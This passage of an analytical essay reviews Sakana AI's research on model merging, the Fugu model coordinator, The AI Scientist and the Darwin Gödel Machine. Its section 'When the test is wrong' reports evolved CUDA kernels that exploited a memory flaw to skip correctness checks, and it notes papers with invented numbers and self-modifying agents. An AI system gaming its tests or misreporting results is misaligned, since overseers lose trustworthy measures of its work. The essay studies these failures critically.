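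Gradient descent had also done most of the optimisation before the search began. A task vector is the sum of the changes that training made to the base model's weights, and Crisostomi gives conditions under which it approximates a gradient. Merging therefore reuses the results of gradient descent. The Japanese model alone had been further trained on 100 billion tokens, which Akiba and colleagues estimate took more than 10,000 GPU hours. Their test with 13B models shows how much the source models matter. Merging raised the Japanese maths score from 13.2% to 31.2%, but this was still well below the smaller merged model's score because the 13B models started out weaker at maths.

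Merging trained models to get more out of them has since become an ordinary part of developing language models, according to Song and Zheng. Common toolkits now include the evolutionary version.

### M2N2 and training from scratch

Sakana's 2025 successor makes more use of ideas specific to evolution. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, introduced M2N2, or Model Merging of Natural Niches. It keeps an archive of models, repeatedly merges two of them, and adds the child if it outperforms the worst model there. Three features set it apart:

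- A movable split point. The earlier method fixed in advance which weights share a setting. M2N2 picks a random point in the list of weights and mixes the parents in one proportion before it and the reverse proportion after it, perhaps 80:20 and then 20:80. Since children can become parents, later models may contain many such boundaries.
- Competition for limited reward. Each training example has a fixed amount of reward, which the models that solve it share. With 20 models in the archive, an example they all solve gives each a twentieth of a point. Solving one that defeats all the others is worth as much as solving 20 of those.
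- Attraction. After choosing one parent for its score, M2N2 favours a partner that succeeds where the first parent fails, especially on examples that few other models solve.

Abrantes and colleagues tested these features on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they started from two networks, one trained on the digits 0 to 4 and the other on 5 to 9, the split point was crucial and attraction helped throughout. An ordinary genetic algorithm did badly because its population quickly became too similar for merging to add much. These results are better evidence for evolution itself than the 2024 result, since competition and mating only make sense in a population.

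M2N2 also evolved a digit classifier from random weights, which Abrantes and colleagues describe as the first use of merging to train a model from scratch. The classifier was about as accurate as one evolved with CMA-ES, and ten runs took about one hour instead of 15. However, the network had only 19,210 weights, while a 7B language model has several hundred thousand times as many, and gradient descent solves MNIST easily. The split point and attraction made little difference in this experiment. The method also relied on random mutation, which Abrantes and colleagues left out of the test with trained networks because it is not effective in larger models. M2N2 does scale to merging language and image models that others have trained, and it achieved state-of-the-art results with them. But the experiment from scratch gives little reason to expect evolution to replace gradient descent for large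 networks.

### Fugu and the coordination of closed models

Merging requires access to a model's weights, and the companies behind the strongest models keep those private. Sakana's product Fugu combines models without needing their weights. It is a language model trained to pass work to other companies' models, which the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) calls workers. The first release used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others.

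The standard version, also called Fugu, builds on a Sakana research system named Trinity. It chooses one worker for each turn of a conversation or coding job. It doesn't write anything to make this choice. A small added component reads the model's internal state and gives each worker a score. Sakana trained it in two stages:

1. Every worker attempted a large set of questions several times. Supervised training then taught Fugu to favour the workers that had done best on each kind of question.
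2. A simplified form of CMA-ES adjusted the same small set of weights on complete coding jobs, using only whether each job succeeded.

The second stage suits evolution well because Fugu can't compute a gradient through another company's private model, and success is known only at the end. Sakana AI found evolution much more stable than further supervised training on those jobs.

Fugu Ultra, the stronger version, builds on a system called the Conductor, which writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, a worker and a list of the earlier results that worker may see. Workers otherwise can't see each other's actions within a plan, because the first one's approach would influence the rest. In training, a plan scored 0 if software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer and 1 if it led to a right one. Reinforcement learning then used gradients to make successful plans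 more likely. Sakana's most capable coordinator is therefore an example of collective intelligence, but its development made little use of evolutionary search.

On 11 benchmarks, Fugu Ultra beat the best of the three named workers on seven, tied on one and lost on three. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best named worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
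| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MRCRv2 (recall from long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the scores for the single models came from their makers. Differences in test set-up could therefore account for gaps of a point or so. The leads on software repair and command-line tasks are larger. The standard Fugu scored ten points below Opus 4.8 on software repair, which shows that a coordinator can also do worse than one of the models it directs.

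Sakana's central claim is that a group of models can have an ability that no member has alone. A higher average score doesn't establish this. Suppose one model solves 70 of 100 tasks, another solves 60, and they have 50 in common. Sending each task to the right model would solve 80, but at least one of the models can already solve each of those tasks alone. To solve more than 80, the models must together solve tasks that neither can solve alone.

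Sakana AI gives examples of this. On a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, Gemini and GPT each gave a partly wrong answer, and a second call to Gemini combined the correct parts. In a programming task, GPT built a server and wrongly concluded that it worked. Opus found that the check had reached a leftover server, and GPT then completed the task. But Gemini or GPT might have caught its own mistakes on another attempt, so the most informative comparison for Fugu Ultra would be with the best single model, given the same budget for retries and checking.

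In two further tests, every system used the same outer procedure. In one, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra's mean error was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In the other, the systems wrote programs to recover the reading order of scattered characters in 25 old Japanese letters. Fugu Ultra's advantage was much clearer here, with a score of 0.776 against 0.642 for the best single model.

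### Dependence on the laboratories that scale

An obvious objection is that Fugu depends on the companies whose strategy Sakana criticises, and its upgrades support this. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that adding the latest frontier models raised scores by as much as 7.9 points. As with the 13B merges, combining better models produced better results. Fugu would also gain less from consulting several suppliers' models if one supplier came to lead on every kind of task.

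Sakana replies that coordination adds something the individual models lack, and that no particular model is essential. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports that Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3 on a test of reading charts, against 29.5 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. The pool of models it coordinates did not include Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, yet it had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. This is good evidence that coordination can sometimes make up for not having the strongest models.

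The company also says that models in the pool can be swapped, so a customer can keep working if one supplier raises its prices or a government restricts exports. This addresses dependence on a single company but not dependence on scaling, because the open models in the pool, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron family, also exist only because someone paid to pretrain them. The technical report still allows a role for scaling, calling coordination a "complementary scaling axis" and saying that progress need not depend solely on the largest training runs.

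Fugu Max, which Sakana AI released alongside the new Ultra in September 2026, is a stronger example of getting more from less. It sends each task to the leanest model that can handle it, and its output costs 40 to 60% less than output from three comparably priced single models. Customers can benefit from that saving regardless of who trained the models in the pool. Sakana also plans to add its own models, and if Sawara is one of them, the pool would include a model whose pretraining Sakana itself paid for.

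## Automating research with open-ended search

The AI Scientist, Sakana's best-known project, applies search to research. Given a broad topic in machine learning, it produces a finished paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) described the first version, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, gave a fuller account. Ha is an author of both papers, as is Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who has long worked on open-ended algorithms.

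### From an idea to a paper

The system is a chain of calls to other companies' language models:

1. **Ideas.** A model proposes research ideas by varying or extending those already in an archive. Each idea has a hypothesis, a plan for experiments and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. **Novelty check.** The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
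3. **Experiments.** It writes code, runs it, tries to repair it after a crash and keeps notes in the style of a lab journal.
4. **Write-up.** It fills in a blank conference paper from the notes and plots, then searches for work to cite.
5. **Review.** A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, produces five reviews and combines them into a verdict.

The first version cost less than $15 per paper. A person had to supply a template, a small working program such as one that trains a tiny transformer on Shakespeare. A coding assistant then edited this program to run up to five experiments, one after another. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that this often led to short-sighted experimentation, so their second version writes its own starting code and organizes its experiments as a tree instead of a single sequence.

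Each node of the tree is one attempt, with its code, results and plots. The program extends several nodes at once. With a set probability, it picks a failed node to debug. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising working node and the program tries to improve it. The search has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. The best node of one stage becomes the root of the next.

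A tree lets the system return to an earlier attempt when a branch goes badly. But the system still pursues whatever looks most promising and drops the other branches after each stage, so the archive of ideas is the more open-ended part of the design.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that the system could "in principle" run in an endless loop, adding its finished papers and their reviews to the archive and using them to develop better ideas. Parts of this loop already work, since new ideas build on old ones and later experiments on earlier ones. But the main tests in *Nature* score each paper separately rather than comparing it with later papers that built on its findings, so they can't show whether the system's knowledge accumulates.

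### Three papers among 43

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment. They told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might come from AI, but not which ones.

According to Yamada and colleagues, the system generated about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, then about twenty more after the team asked for real-world applications. The team picked three ideas, ran the system several times on each and chose the best manuscript for each to submit, but nobody edited the code, results or text.

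One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that, because of the withdrawal, the organisers skipped a final stage at which they could in theory have rejected the paper, though they told the team they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The workshop accepted 70% of papers, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

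The test shows that the system can produce a paper that passes review at a workshop, which is all that Yamada and colleagues set out to learn. Three papers reveal little about how often it can do so. If each had had an ordinary submission's 70% chance, one or none would still have passed about 22% of the time:

$$0.3^3 + 3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.216$$

These three papers were also selected from a larger output. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have written the same papers and others, at a greater total cost. That's true, but someone would then have had to find the good ones, and recognising good work is a large part of research.

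The successful paper tested whether a network generalises better to new combinations of familiar parts if training discourages large changes in its internal representations from one step to the next. It found no significant improvement. When the team examined the code, it found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, a serious flaw in a study of generalisation. The reviewers had asked for a clearer motivation and a wider range of experiments. Peer reviewers mostly judge what a paper reports, so passing review is weak evidence that the experiment was sound.

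An independent test of the first version went worse. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, used it to study how recommender systems could save energy. The system labelled all 12 ideas novel, including two that the testers had supplied and a well-known technique called micro-batching. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers, and the median paper cited five sources. One experiment was supposed to try four values of a setting but used the same value throughout.

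Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that each paper cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human effort. Their evaluation used only one dataset and one template, and the tree search has since replaced the version they tested.

### The Automated Reviewer

If people can't read everything the system writes, a program has to sort it. Lu and colleagues tested one such program, the Automated Reviewer, on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. They compared its results with those of a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers.

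| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepts a rejected paper | Rejects an accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Human | 66% | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers. For the first row, that is 1 − (0.45 + 0.17)/2 = 0.69. The 2025 papers came out after the reviewing model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the decisions. The program and the human reviewers have similar accuracy, but the program accepts too many papers and the human reviewers reject too many.

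Accepting bad papers is a worse fault than rejecting good ones when a system can write hundreds of papers. Suppose it writes 100 papers and 10 deserve acceptance. At the rates in the first row, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 40 of the 90 bad ones, so about one accepted paper in six would be good. Reviewers with the human error rates would accept 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, or one good paper in four. A search that builds on accepted papers would therefore build mostly on bad ones. It would also tend to favour whatever impresses the reviewer, whether or not the science is good.

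Whether the automated reviewer errs toward accepting or rejecting papers depends heavily on the model it uses. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 1%. When Beel and colleagues gave the first version's reviewer ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

### Better models, better papers

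Lu and colleagues also ran The AI Scientist with a series of language models, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025, and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Papers from newer models tended to score higher, and a linear fit to release date explained about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). In a second test, scores rose as the tree search ran more experiments per paper.

Sakana AI overstates the first result by calling it "a clear scaling law". A scaling law relates performance to a measured quantity such as computation, but newer models differ from older ones in size, data and training methods. The trend line also combines results from both versions of The AI Scientist. *The AI Scientist* (2026), an article from the Vector Institute, where Clune also does research, more cautiously treats release date as a proxy for a model's capability. On that reading, the system's output,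 like Fugu's, depends on the quality of other companies' models.

Jones made much the same point in March. According to MUIP, he said that AI could not at first do research from start to finish, and that simply waiting for the next generation of language models made it possible. But people still had to build the research system. Jones said the project began when individual researchers asked whether automated science had become possible, which they could do because they had time to explore.

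The second test suggests that more search helps, but it doesn't show whether open-ended search beats other kinds. Testing that requires keeping the language model the same and changing how the search chooses what to build on.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes a change and tests the result.

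It evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The first agent could run commands and overwrite whole files, and little else. The search then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model reads a record of the parent's failures and proposes one general improvement.
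3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The search tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the search is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker, less explored agent.

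After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These were good results for early 2025, when the best open-source agent checked by the SWE-bench team scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks. Current models do far better. The evolved agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best one.

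Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The Polyglot scores here come from a small subset of its tasks, on which the full method reached 38.0%:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always change the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but always branch from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
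| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Comparing the full method with the run without an archive overstates the benefit of open-ended search, because that run had to keep building on the latest agent and couldn't undo harmful changes. Always branching from the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full method beat it by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. The best SWE-bench agent also descended from two that had scored worse than their parents. This supports Stanley and Lehman's argument that a search should keep candidates that don't yet look like progress.

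The Darwin Gödel Machine is the most direct evidence in Sakana AI's work that open-ended search helps when the language model stays the same. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report that progress without self-modification tapered off quickly, so more money might not have closed the gap, but a comparison at equal cost would settle the question.

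Picking the best of many agents also inflates its score, because some of its success on the tasks used to compare them is luck. The best agent scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, seven points lower than on the subset. Much of the improvement was still general, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used in its evolution.

Changing the language model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%, so the evolved program mattered far more than the newer model. But on Polyglot, replacing OpenAI's o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the first agent's score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of evolution had achieved. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it lost nearly all of its advantage over the first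 agent.

The DGM can't change its language model or the rules for choosing parents. Later systems have relaxed the second limit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, rather than by the agent's own score.

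### When the test is wrong

Evolutionary search needs reliable scoring, as Sakana learned in February 2025 after announcing the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times. Some kernels were bogus, exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct answers. In its apology, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company says the search also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks.

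Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, later measured the effect of such loopholes with a revised system. Its average speedup on a standard benchmark was 3.13 times, but this fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the exploitable tasks. A 49% gain is still useful, but most of the apparent improvement came from flaws in the test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats exploiting such flaws as a central failure of systems that repeatedly optimise code. The risk is greater for The AI Scientist, because a program can check a kernel's output against the right answer, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a paper is good science.

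The AI CUDA Engineer and the DGM also depend on having a score to improve. Visitors to Picbreeder bred pictures without a target, and neither system tests whether language models can explore that way.

### Evolution at the laboratories that scale

Companies that invest heavily in scaling use evolutionary search too. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models write variations on programs, an automatic test scores them, and a database of earlier programs supplies material for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%.
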